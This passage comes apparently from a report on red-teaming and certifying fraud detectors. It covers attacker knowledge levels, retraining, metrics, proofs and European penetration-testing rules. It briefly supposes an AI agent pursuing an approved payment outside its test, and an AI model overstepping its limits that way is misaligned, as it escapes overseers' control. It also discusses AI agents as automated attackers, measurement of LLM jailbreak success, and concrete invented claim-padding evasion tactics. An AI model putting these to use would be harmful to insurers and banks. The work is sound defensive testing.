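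### Why one attacker isn't enough

The result of a test with a single attacker is hard to interpret. If an insider with full knowledge of the detector gets through, the bank doesn't know whether an ordinary thief could. If an outsider fails, the bank doesn't know whether the detector is strong or the outsider just didn't know how it works. Running at least three attackers with different levels of knowledge lets the bank tell these possibilities apart.

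| Attacker | What the attacker has | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Ordinary customer messages and a limited number of live attempts | Real fraudsters could probably do it now | Little comfort, because a larger or luckier gang might succeed |
| Surrogate builder | The same, plus knowledge of the inputs and similar data for building an imitation | Anyone who obtains such data can practise in private | Imitations of this quality don't transfer well |
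| Insider | The model, thresholds, rules and investigators' instructions | A leak would expose the bank | The best evidence of strength, if the attack was competent |

The surrogate builder is a plausible attacker, because former employees and vendors' manuals can reveal a lot about a detector. *FRAUDability* (2023) describes an attacker who knows the detector's inputs and learning method but not the bank's data, and who trains a surrogate fraud detector on substitute data. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers used an imitation model to get past Proofpoint's commercial email filter.

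The gap between the surrogate builder and the insider shows roughly how much the bank's secrecy protects the model, though one leaked file could remove that protection. The gap can be large. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) compared the two on a simple regression model. An attacker who had only substitute data did about as well as one with full knowledge when the changes were small, but clearly worse when they were larger. When the goal was to shift the model's whole range of predictions, the attacker with substitute data never succeeded.

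A bank would gain little by hiding its model from attackers who already knew its inputs, if its detectors behaved like the Android malware detectors studied in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). Attackers in that study hid malware by adding up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Against ordinary detectors, attackers who picked pieces blindly evaded detection 62.3% of the time on average. Those who knew which features the detectors used, and picked at random from the pieces that affected those features, succeeded 82.8% of the time, and those with full knowledge succeeded 96.4% of the time.

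More knowledge doesn't guarantee a better attack, though. One search in the same study used the detector's responses to guide its choices and succeeded only 61.3% of the time, less often than random picking from the same pool of pieces. A certifier who ran only that search would have judged the detectors much stronger than they were. As in image research, a guided search that does worse than random picking suggests a weak attack, and the team should try another.

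### People, algorithms and AI agents

Human testers, search algorithms and AI agents find different weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues recall that the best way to attack image classifiers was usually to write a simple program and let it run, because programs found deceptive images far better than any human could. Skilled people still routinely beat programs at attacking language models. A payment consists mostly of numbers and categories, so search algorithms should do well against payment detectors. An insurance claim includes a story and photographs and may involve a dishonest garage, so people have more to contribute when testing claims classifiers.

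People who have investigated fraud also know simple tricks that a red team may never consider if it starts with gradient-based attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The sample excluded any pages that fooled the detector completely, so the study may have missed more sophisticated attacks. In another case, American prosecutors said that a man wore various wigs to get past a face-recognition check as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

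An AI agent can read a detector's documentation, write an attack program, invent a cover story and revise it after a refusal, all many times a day. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, survive attacks devised by AI agents. *AutoDojo*, released in June 2026, offers an automated attacker that adapts to each defence while seeing only what an outsider can see.

In October 2026, APEX tried AutoDojo's attacker on a system that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it improved only slightly on the original, fixed attacks. APEX left this setting out of its main adaptive results because it put so little extra pressure on the defences, and warned that the finding might not extend to other attacks or models. A certifier who gets such a result should treat it as a failed attempt at a test and look for a stronger attacker. Google DeepMind's comparison of four AI attackers showed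 that the choice of attacker clearly matters.

The targets in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how much it would cost to run an agent against a fraud detector. Agents will probably make adaptation cheaper for both testers and fraudsters. If so, a certificate based on tests with last year's agents will go out of date even if the detector never changes.

It makes sense for people to choose the frauds and check the results, for agents to propose attacks and write the documents, and for search algorithms to tune the numbers. The agents should have access only to the copy, not to the live system or the internet. Otherwise, an agent told to get a payment approved might look for a way to do it outside the test.

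### Detectors that retrain

Freezing the detector makes a test repeatable, but many firms retrain theirs every few months on recent cases. Some of those cases may be attacks, and a test on one frozen version doesn't show how they can change the detector that later frauds will face.

Herzog and colleagues measured the effect on malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then updated it every month. At each update, the detector picked the 400 new apps with the least certain classifications, and the researchers supplied the correct labels, as a human analyst would. The results cover 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024. In one experiment, an attacker with full knowledge disguised the malware, but the disguised apps never entered the training data. In another, the disguised apps replaced the originals, so the detectors could learn from them.

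The table gives the share of detected malware that the attacker hid and the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Hidden, attacks kept out of retraining | Hidden, attacks included | F1 with no attacker | F1 with attacks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 100% | 80.7% | 38.1 | 9.1 |
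| RAMDA (neural network) | 64.4% | 36.2% | 36.3 | 25.2 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| MalSets (the researchers' own) | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The two evasion columns use slightly different averages over the months, but the main differences are far too large to be explained by this. Retraining on the attacks helped DRMD a great deal but did not help DREBIN. RAMDA was the hardest of the ordinary detectors to fool when the attacks were left out of retraining, but DRMD overtook it when they were included. A certifier who compared RAMDA and DRMD only with the attacks left out would have preferred the wrong one for a firm that retrains on them.

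The researchers also tried a more careful attacker, who kept changing each app until the detector was confident it was harmless and so was unlikely to pick it for labelling. LightGBM's F1 score fell further, from 9.1 to 5.4. A fraudster could similarly aim for scores well below the threshold, where investigators don't look.

MalSets resisted every attack because the malware score it gives an app can't fall when someone adds code. But this guarantee made it less accurate when nobody was attacking than a similar detector without it, which had an F1 score of 48.1. The guarantee would also be hard to reproduce in fraud detection, because the attackers in this study could only add to an app, whereas a thief can also reduce the price of an order.

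The study is only an analogy for fraud. Retraining helped there because analysts labeled the disguised apps correctly. An insurer usually records a disguised fraud that gets through as an honest claim, so retraining on it could make the classifier worse. Herzog and colleagues didn't test poisoning.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to insert enough transactions to affect training, because production systems process so many every day. The argument is convincing for card payments but weaker for insurers, which handle far fewer claims and have very few confirmed frauds to learn from.

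The red team can measure the effect of its attacks by running three copies of the detector through several rounds of retraining. The first copy sees no attacks. The team attacks the second but keeps the attack cases out of its training data. It also attacks the third, and adds those cases to the training data with the labels that the firm would really have given them, after the usual delay. Without the first copy, the team couldn't distinguish the effect of the attacks from ordinary changes in customers' behaviour.

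### Independence, permission and secrecy

Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, though they admit that this is difficult and time-consuming. Developers should also try to break their own systems, since they know them best. But they have little reason to keep going once the results look good, as the many broken defences in image research showed. NIST's guide doesn't say how independent a tester has to be.

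For certification, a reasonable minimum is that the testers didn't build or repair the detector and that their fee doesn't depend on the result. It would also help if the certifier chose them, because a vendor would be tempted to pick the most lenient testers. Outside testers may know little about claims, so the team should include someone who has investigated claims.

The testers also need written authorisation from the insurer, because filing a false claim may be fraud and breaking into the insurer's systems may be a computer crime. Authorisation removes most of the risk, but the insurer can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to others, such as a credit bureau or a cloud provider. The document should name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and a person who can stop the test at any time. The team should not bribe a real employee or deceive a real garage, and should instead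 assume that the attempt would have worked.

Using synthetic customers protects most personal data, but some risk remains. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which someone queries a model to find out whether a particular person was in its training data, or to reconstruct part of that data. The insurer should therefore guard the testers' copy of the model as carefully as it guards customer records, and have the testers delete that copy and any surrogates when the exercise ends.

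The findings are also dangerous, because a full report shows how to defraud the insurer. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered to share code or examples. All but one of the teams replied and accepted that the attacks worked. The researchers then released their code publicly. That is appropriate for scientific research, but in an insurance test only the people making the repairs, the firm's validators, the certifier and the supervisor need the details. The public version of the certificate can give the detector's version, the threat model and the overall results. If the weakness is in a vendor's product, the vendor's other customers also need a warning, and the contract should specify who gives it.

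### An example with a motor claims detector

The numbers in this example are invented. An insurer handles 40,000 motor claims a year. Its detector consists of a scoring model, a vendor's photo checker, some fixed rules and a team of investigators. One rule lets repairs under $2,000 skip the photo check. Another automatically pays claims with mid-range scores when more than 300 cases are waiting.

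**Threat model.** The attackers are a gang of drivers and garages who use the padded repair bill described earlier, a $3,000 estimate for a $1,200 dent. The garage keeps a fifth of the overcharge. An attack succeeds if the driver gains at least $500 and the insurer pays without calling in an investigator. The gang can change the estimate, the description, the photographs and the choice of garage, but not the insurer's records. It may file 60 practice claims in total, and it loses any policy that an investigator examines.

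**Preparation.** The insurer freezes the classifier version, and the testers build a copy with 5,000 synthetic policyholders. They run 500 old claims through the copy, and 12 decisions differ from the live system's because the copy lacks a weather data feed, which the testers then add.

**The attack.** After practising, each attacker disguises the same 100 new padded claims. A former claims investigator checks every reported success.

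| Attack | Reported successes | Rejected by the checker | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| List of old tricks | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Outsider | 45 | 4 | 41 |
| Surrogate builder | 66 | 14 | 52 |
| Insider | 81 | 7 | 74 |

The outsider notices that estimates of $3,000 often lead to requests for more photographs, while estimates of $1,900 never do. After 11 practice claims, the outsider settles on $1,950. The driver then keeps $600 of the $750 excess, so the fraud is still worth committing.

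The surrogate builder trains an imitation of the model on similar data and learns that the model is more likely to flag claims with long hours of labour. A search program then moves the cost from labour to parts. This produces many of the rejected claims, including one that lists two left front doors for the same car.

The insider reads the rule about the waiting list and has the gang file its claims in the week after a hailstorm, when the investigators can't keep up. A tester who attacked only the scoring model would have missed this weakness.

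**Repair and retest.** The insurer extends the photo check to all claims, ends automatic payments and retrains the model on the successful attacks. Only 5 of the insider's 74 successful attacks still work when the testers replay them. A new team then attacks the repaired version from scratch, with 60 fresh practice claims and 100 new padded claims. Its outsider succeeds 24 times, its surrogate builder 33 times and its insider 47 times. The new outsider's best method is to split the damage between two small claims a few months apart, which nobody tried in the first round.

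The repairs also made the detector stop more honest claims. Out of 2,000 honest test claims, it stopped 40 before the repairs and 58 after them. Over a year, that comes to about 360 more honest customers with a delayed claim. The insurer has to decide whether the improvement is worth these delays, and the certifier has to decide whether the remaining successful attacks are acceptable.

The insurer retrains every quarter and treats each claim it paid without investigation as honest. The testers let the outsider file 100 padded claims a quarter and add the results to the training data with those labels. After two rounds, the outsider succeeds 31 times out of 100, compared with 25 against a copy trained without the attacks. About 24 mislabelled frauds a quarter are enough to matter, even among 10,000 claims, because the insurer confirms only about 60 frauds in the same period. The insurer could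 limit the damage by investigating a random sample of small paid claims before each retraining.

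## How to measure and report the results

Researchers who publish attacks on classifiers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that worked. That rate depends on several choices that testers often leave unstated, beginning with which cases they count. Suppose the example bank's detector normally flags 800 of 1,000 frauds, and an attacker disguises those 800 and gets 200 of them through. The attack success rate is 25%, but the detector now misses 400 frauds, including the 200 it already missed, so recall has dropped from 80% to 60%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the success rate and the accuracy under attack add up to 100% only if the testers start from cases the model originally got right.

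The number of tries matters even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a language model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% drew 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the other drew only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better.

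Counting invalid records, meaning ones that could not exist, can also change which product appears most robust. Zeng and colleagues attacked three models of online payments with a program that had access only to the models' outputs. A neural network held up best and XGBoost worst when they counted every altered record, but the order reversed when they removed the invalid ones. They recommend reporting how well the model ranks cases before and after the attack, and how many successful attacks were valid.

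### Recall, attempts and money

For a fraud detector, the basic measurement is recall under attack at a fixed false-positive rate. The testers use honest cases to set the threshold that gives this rate, for example the bank's 0.5%, and don't change it during the test. Otherwise the bank could lower the threshold until the attacks failed, which would also stop more honest payments. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the detector would stop 19,980 honest payments instead of 4,995.

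Recall under attack also depends on how often the attacker may try. For n frauds, let F(q) be the number that the attacker gets past the detector at least once within q attempts. Then

S(q) = F(q) / n

is the success rate for a budget of q attempts, and recall under attack is 1 − S(q). A report should give S(q) for several budgets, because a detector that stops nearly everything on the first attempt may stop very little by the twentieth. Practice attempts, whose lessons the attacker can apply to many frauds, need a separate count.

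Neither measure accounts for the size of each fraud. If one detector misses 300 frauds of $50 each and another misses 100 of $500 each, the second has better recall but loses $50,000, while the first loses $15,000. Testers should therefore also report the money lost.

The attacker's expected profit shows whether anyone would bother with the attack. With the gain g, the cost of the disguise c, the chance of passing p and the loss from a flag k as before, a gang that spends s on its search and then commits N frauds expects to make

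N · (p·g − c − (1 − p)·k) − s.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measured an attacker's profit from attacks on models that screen online payments. The attacker could change the card type, email domain and device, paying for each change. The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

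Those averages leave out failed attempts. That is reasonable for their attacker, who could look up the model's score before committing the fraud, but a thief usually learns that an attempt has failed when the payment is declined. If each failure costs a $20 card, the $125 attack is profitable only when at least 14% of attempts pass, and the $10 attack only when at least 67% do.

Their experiments also show why a report should give both success rates and profit. On home loans, they trained some models to resist any attacker with a fixed budget, regardless of how much the fraud was worth. This training did little against attackers who chose their targets by profit, and with one setting it even raised the attackers' profit.

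### Persistence and adaptation

At 80% recall, a classifier misses 20% of undisguised frauds. If a thief makes five independent attempts and learns nothing between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Repetition alone could therefore explain a red team's 67% success rate within five attempts, and only a higher rate is evidence of adaptation.

The 67% baseline assumes that every fraud has the same chance of getting past the detector and that attempts are independent. Both assumptions raise the baseline. If half the frauds have a 40% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 20%, but repeated attempts help only the first half. And if the thief resubmits an identical payment to a detector that always repeats its verdict, repeated attempts don't help at all.

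| Attempts | Every fraud has a 20% chance | Half have 40%, half have none | Verdict never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

An attacker who succeeds 60% of the time in five attempts seems to have learned nothing if the first column describes the detector, but has clearly learned something if the second does. Testers therefore need to measure the baseline with a second attacker who gets the same frauds and number of attempts but ignores the feedback. If that baseline is 99%, there is almost no room to see learning, and the testers should compare the two attackers with fewer attempts.

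Research on language models shows how much the baseline can matter. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and reported a success rate of 88% for the best method and below 60% for most. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

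A simpler design lets the attacker practise first and then allows one attempt at each new fraud. In the motor claims example, 20 of 100 padded claims got through without a disguise, compared with 41 of 100 after the outsider had practised. Because each fraud gets only one attempt, the 21-point difference can't come from repeated tries. With only 100 claims in each group, though, the true gain could be from about 9 to 33 points.

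### What it means to find no successful attack

Suppose testers draw 300 altered frauds at random from a collection and the detector flags all of them. If a fraction p of the collection evaded the detector, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the collection evades the detector. For other sample sizes, if the detector again flags every draw, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of draws.

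Even a 1% success rate may not be reassuring, because a gang that made 300 such attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

More seriously, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those tested, so a clean result from random draws is almost no evidence about an attacker who learns from the classifier's answers. In the earlier search for a hidden threshold between 1 and 1,024, a random guess has one chance in 1,024 of hitting the highest value that passes. An attacker who made 300 random guesses would miss it about 75% of the time, whereas one who used each answer to choose the next guess would always find it within ten.

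A failed search for attacks is harder to interpret than a successful one. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The attempts in a search also depend on each other, and nobody knows what a better searcher would have tried. One way to analyse failed searches statistically is to count teams instead of attempts. If ten independent red teams all fail, the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If only one team has tried and failed, it could be as high as 95%.

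A certifier can make a failed search for weaknesses more informative by planting some in a copy of the detector without telling the testing team. If the team finds nine of ten planted weaknesses, its failure to find any others is stronger evidence that the detector is robust than if it finds only two. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, though, so this method is mainly useful for detecting inadequate testing.

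### Proofs instead of attacks

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole set of changes, including those nobody thought of trying. For decision trees, a computer can sometimes check the whole set exactly. Trees treat all values between two split points alike, so only finitely many versions of a payment need checking. A solver looks for one end point in each tree such that the end points don't contradict each other and the total score is low enough to pass. If several combinations work, it picks the one that is easiest for the attacker to reach. If none works, the solver has proved that no change in the set can evade the classifier.

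Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, used such a solver as their strongest attacker and noted that it could take up to an hour per case on a large model. At that speed, checking the 800 frauds the bank catches would take 33 days on one machine, or eight hours on a hundred, which seems practical for a certificate. The proof covers only the frauds in the test, but ordinary sampling statistics do apply here because the solver has already done the search.

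Verifying larger models may not be feasible. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), a preliminary study on six datasets, found that verification time grew exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. Boosted trees such as XGBoost were far easier to verify than random forests.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to count the regions, across all possible inputs, where changing chosen fields greatly changes the output. On models with 10 to 100 trees, their program solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, and fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 splitting values. A certifier who only checks individual frauds faces an easier problem, but a detector with several hundred deep trees would still be well outside the range they tested.

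*Randomised smoothing* works for almost any model. The defender adds random noise to a case many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and uses the majority verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the true share of copies with the winning verdict is at least p, that verdict can't change unless the attacker moves the case further than a certain distance. For a detector with two verdicts, the formula in *Position* (2025), a paper that argues certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, becomes

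r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ at 0.5 and p at 90%, r is 0.64. If payments have a standard deviation of $200 and the model measures amounts in that unit, the thief could change the amount by up to $128 without changing the verdict, provided nothing else changed.

A thief who cuts an order from $500 to $50 moves it by 2.25 units. To cover a change that large with the same noise, p would have to exceed 99.9996%. To establish this with 95% confidence, the bank would need nearly 900,000 noisy copies, all with the same verdict. More noise would reduce the number of copies needed but would also make honest and fraudulent payments harder to tell apart.

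Guaranteeing stability against even much smaller changes already reduces accuracy substantially. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report that, with 2,000 model runs per picture, the smoothed model was both correct and provably stable within a distance of only 0.14 on 56% of the pictures in a standard collection of photographs.

Another method needs less computation, with one run for the certificate and 50 to choose the verdict. It guarantees only that, on average, it will certify a verdict that an attacker has changed for at most, say, 5% of inputs. This would be dangerous for the example bank, where only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, because every fraud could get through with a certificate and the average would still be well under 5%. The bank could calibrate the method on known frauds alone, but the guarantee would then hold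 only if future frauds, before the attacker's changes, resembled the known ones.

Fraud data cause further difficulties for smoothing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 study of network traffic, found that tree models were unstable under noise unless trained with it, so the method usually produced no certificate. Categories, such as the device and the type of shop, are another obstacle because a thief can easily change them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested a linear model on census records. Over 30% of records were still correctly classified and certified at a distance of 1.9 when the attacker could change only numbers, but nothing was certifiable beyond 0.75 when the attacker could also change two categories.

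The simplest way to guarantee robustness is to build a model that ignores every field an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues used such models for comparison. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on online payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, not far above the 50.1% from guessing. These losses are large, but the payment result shows that a bank can sometimes get most of the accuracy from fields an attacker can't change.

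Of these proofs, exact verification of trees comes closest to covering the changes that real fraudsters make. The solver accepts any total cost that is the sum of the costs of changing each field, so a certifier can price each change in dollars, freeze the age of the account and require valid categories. It can also handle some linked fields, such as a loan's instalment and amount, which are proportional once the rate and term are fixed. Using such costs in training can also improve the model. In a case study of Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues trained models with estimated costs, and the best one was 10.6 times as expensive to evade as an ordinary model.

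A proof about one payment doesn't cover a thief who splits the purchase across three cards, or an investigator who believes a false story. The word "certification" also doesn't always imply protection from attackers. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) certifies sets of fraud rules against changes in the data that are unrelated to the detector, and explicitly doesn't claim robustness to evasion. According to the study, covering evasion would require a threat model, costs, and a defensible map from a fraudster's actions to the model's inputs. Any proof about fraud needs the same map, and an error in it would make a correct proof irrelevant.

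### When two red teams disagree

Two teams can test the same detector and get very different results because one had more skilled testers, more time or a newer AI model. A report should therefore give the number of testers and their experience, the days they worked, the tools and model versions they used, the number of attempts they made and what they could see of the detector. Readers can then judge whether a difference between two results comes from the detectors or from the testing effort.

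Teams may also disagree about what counts as a success. If the true success rate is α, and a reviewer recognises a share t of real successes but wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the reported rate will on average be

t·α + f·(1 − α).

Suppose half the attacks in a test succeed. A reviewer who recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes will report a 60% success rate. A reviewer who recognizes 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures will report 46%. Both are right 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that testers should report the reviewer's errors separately for each system and each attack. In a fraud test, two reviewers could check the same sample of claims without knowing which team made them.

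An apparent difference can also be due to chance. On the anonymised card data from 2013, the neural network that Zeng and colleagues attacked scored 0.683 before the attack and 0.598 after it. But the standard deviations across three runs were 0.189 and 0.262, so the drop of 0.085 is well within the variation between runs.

Each attack also needs a control run in which the testers alter the same fields at the same total cost, but choose the values at random from those that are feasible. If the attack gets 41 of 100 frauds through and the random changes get 20, the attacker's choices mattered. If the random changes get 38 through, the red team's choices added little. That result is worse for the bank, because fraudsters could do nearly as well without choosing values carefully.

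The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same, the second team rediscovered a third of the first team's list. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30, of which the teams together found 18. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

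After the test, the firm should keep the successful attacks and run them again whenever it updates the detector. Passing these *regression tests* shows only that the detector stops those particular attacks. It helps to save the method as well as the altered case, because a retrained detector may stop a repair estimate of $1,950 but miss one of $1,700 made in the same way. The certifier might also keep some of the attacks secret, because a vendor could otherwise train the detector to recognise those specific cases.

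### The report and the pass mark

The table lists the minimum contents of a report, using the repaired motor claims detector as an example. The figures are invented, and some are new. They are based on the gang gaining $640 from the insurer for each paid claim and losing $300 on each failed one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was tested | Frozen version of the model, photo checker, rules and investigators |
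| Threat model | Padded repair bills, with the insurer's own records out of reach |
| Access and attempts | Outsider, surrogate builder and insider, with 60 practice claims and one attempt at each of 100 new claims |
| Effort | Four testers for 15 days, with a list of tools and AI models |
| False positives | 58 of 2,000 honest claims, or 2.9% |
| Controls | 14 of 100 claims paid without a disguise, 17 with random changes |
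| Recall under attack | Outsider 76%, surrogate builder 67%, insider 53% |
| Money lost per 100 claims | $15,360, $21,120 and $30,080 |
| Gang's expected profit per claim, before practice costs | −$74, $10 and $142 |
| Checking | Share of results on which two reviewers disagreed |
| Limits | Methods that failed, attacks left untried, and changes to the detector that would require a new test |

A certifier could reduce these results to a pass mark, such as recall under attack of at least 70% at a false-positive rate of no more than 3%. A pass mark is easy to write into a contract, and a buyer with no specialist staff can use it. But the certifier has to specify which attacker the mark applies to, because this detector passes against the outsider and fails against the other two.

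It also turns a small and uncertain difference into a yes or no. The outsider's 76% comes from 100 claims, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%, and that range doesn't account for how results might vary with a different red team. It would take roughly 200 claims to show that a result of 76% is clearly above the mark.

Vendors can also retake a test until they pass. A detector with a true recall of 65% would reach the pass mark of 70% in about 17% of such tests. If the vendor could take the test three times and publish only the best result, it would pass about 43% of the time. The certifier should therefore record every test, including the failures.

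A graded result avoids the sudden jump at 70% and keeps information that the pass mark discards. Here it would show that the fraud loses money for an outsider, roughly breaks even for someone with a good imitation of the model, and pays well for an insider. An insurer worried about staff leaks would interpret that differently from one that mainly faces opportunistic drivers. However, grades are harder to enforce, and a vendor will advertise the most flattering one. A reasonable compromise is to require the lower end of the uncertainty range to clear a pass mark for the outsider, and to publish grades for the other two attackers.

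## Bank penetration tests and face-liveness certificates as precedents

Regulators already require some large European banks to hire people to attack their computer systems. In this *threat-led penetration testing*, the testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to target each bank. Laboratories also test *liveness checks*, the software that decides whether someone opening an account on a phone is in front of the camera or holding up a photograph. The bank tests give attackers a lot of freedom but produce no score, while the liveness tests produce a score from a fairly fixed set of attacks.

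### Which firms have to test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires firms selected by authorities to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, although an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often (EUR-Lex). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard, sets out the details and copies the method of TIBER-EU, an earlier European Central Bank framework. Firms may still use TIBER-EU where it is consistent with the new rules.

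The selection favours large firms. It covers banks that regulators class as systemically important, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Insurers have to meet two sets of thresholds, and one way to meet the second is to have more than €3 billion in annual premiums. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test, or add one that doesn't meet the thresholds. A medium-sized insurer that buys its claims classifier from a vendor would normally not be selected.

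The UK's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014 and sets no fixed interval between tests. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test takes place when the regulator requests one as part of its supervision, when the firm volunteers, or when an incident prompts the regulator to request one.

### From intelligence to attack

An EU test starts with research into who might attack the bank and how. An outside company spends about four weeks looking for leaked passwords, exposed software and useful details that employees have posted online. It also profiles likely attackers and proposes scenarios, which together must cover stopping a service, corrupting data and stealing confidential information. The bank's test leader picks at least three scenarios. At most one of these may involve a threat that the research doesn't support, such as an attack that nobody has yet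 tried.

The testers then turn the scenarios into a plan with *flags*, which are targets such as control of a payment system. They attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the attack, because security staff who expected it would be more alert than usual.

Testers can change the plan during the attack if the control team leader and the authority's test managers approve. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a *leg-up*, such as a login to the internal network, so they can test the defences further in. The final report has to list every leg-up, because readers might otherwise think an outsider had reached the payment system unaided.

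CBEST works similarly. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* suggests about 10 weeks for intelligence and 14 for penetration testing, and puts the average project at 9 to 12 months. The intelligence company keeps supplying new information during the attack, and the testers can adjust their scenarios to use it. At the end, the testers give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This is useful because real attackers may spend months preparing and ignore the legal limits that testers must respect.

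These attacks are adaptive in the sense used for fraud tests. But neither regime keeps the target unchanged during the test, so the bank may install a security update halfway through.

### Who attacks and what the supervisor gets

The European Commission requires an external testing team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. The team members must also have five earlier assignments between them. The required skills include social engineering, finding software vulnerabilities and knowledge of the bank's business, but not machine learning or fraud investigation.

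The largest eurozone banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers. Other firms can use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must hire external testers for every third test. The intelligence company must always be external. CBEST requires external companies for both testing and intelligence. These companies need accreditation from the Bank of England and must have certified individuals in charge.

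After an EU test, the testers and the bank's security staff replay the attack together. The authority receives a summary of the routes the testers tried, the flags they captured and missed, any leg-ups, the weaknesses they found and the bank's plan to fix them. It then issues an attestation that gives the dates of the test, the length of the attack phase, the business functions in scope and the documents the authority examined, but no score.

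The test has no pass mark either. The attestation confirms that the bank ran the test properly, mainly so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test without ordering another. A bank can receive it whether the testers captured every flag or none. The Bank of England likewise describes CBEST as "not a pass/fail test", although supervisors track the repairs afterwards, often for six to twelve months.

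A pass-or-fail mark might do harm, because a bank that could fail would have a reason to keep its weakest systems out of scope or hire lenient testers. Even without a mark, the Bank of England asks testing companies to report clients who exclude vulnerable systems, warn their security staff or press for a favourable report. But a buyer can't use an attestation to compare two banks, and a certificate for fraud detectors would have to let buyers compare them.

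### What the tests have found and what they cost

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. These included exploiting weak passwords, unpatched software, and helpdesks that did little to check callers' identities. The number of failed attempts isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. A tactic is also only one step in an attack, so a bank where testers used 50 may have been no easier to break into than one where they used 20.

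The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) describes largely the same weaknesses. The Bank doesn't name the firms, and different ones may have taken part each year, so the repeated findings don't show whether the tests lead to improvement. A second test of the same firm by a different team would measure this better.

Prices for these tests are harder to find than their results. The EU standard and the CBEST guide describe the work involved but give no prices. As a rough illustration, suppose an EU test uses the smallest permitted team, three testers, for 12 weeks and two intelligence specialists for four weeks, all working full time at an invented rate of €1,500 a day. The 220 days of work would cost €330,000, excluding the bank's own staff and any repairs. A large bank could afford this every three years, but for a small insurer the cost might exceed the fraud losses that the test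 would prevent.

### Has a fraud model been in scope?

Neither CBEST report mentions a fraud or claims classifier, and there is no public sign that testers have attacked one. This doesn't prove that they never have, because the reports describe only the most significant findings and individual results stay confidential.

An EU penetration test must cover some or all of a bank's critical or important functions, which would normally include payments. A fraud detector that screens those payments is one of the systems supporting that function, so the rules would allow the bank to include it in the test.

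In practice, testers may never test the detector. A tester might take over an employee's computer and reach the screen that releases transfers. If the flag is access to that screen, the test ends there, and nobody learns whether the detector would have stopped a fraudulent $50,000 transfer. The bank could instead set the flag as a completed transfer to an account the testers control, which would test the detector, but only against one kind of fraud.

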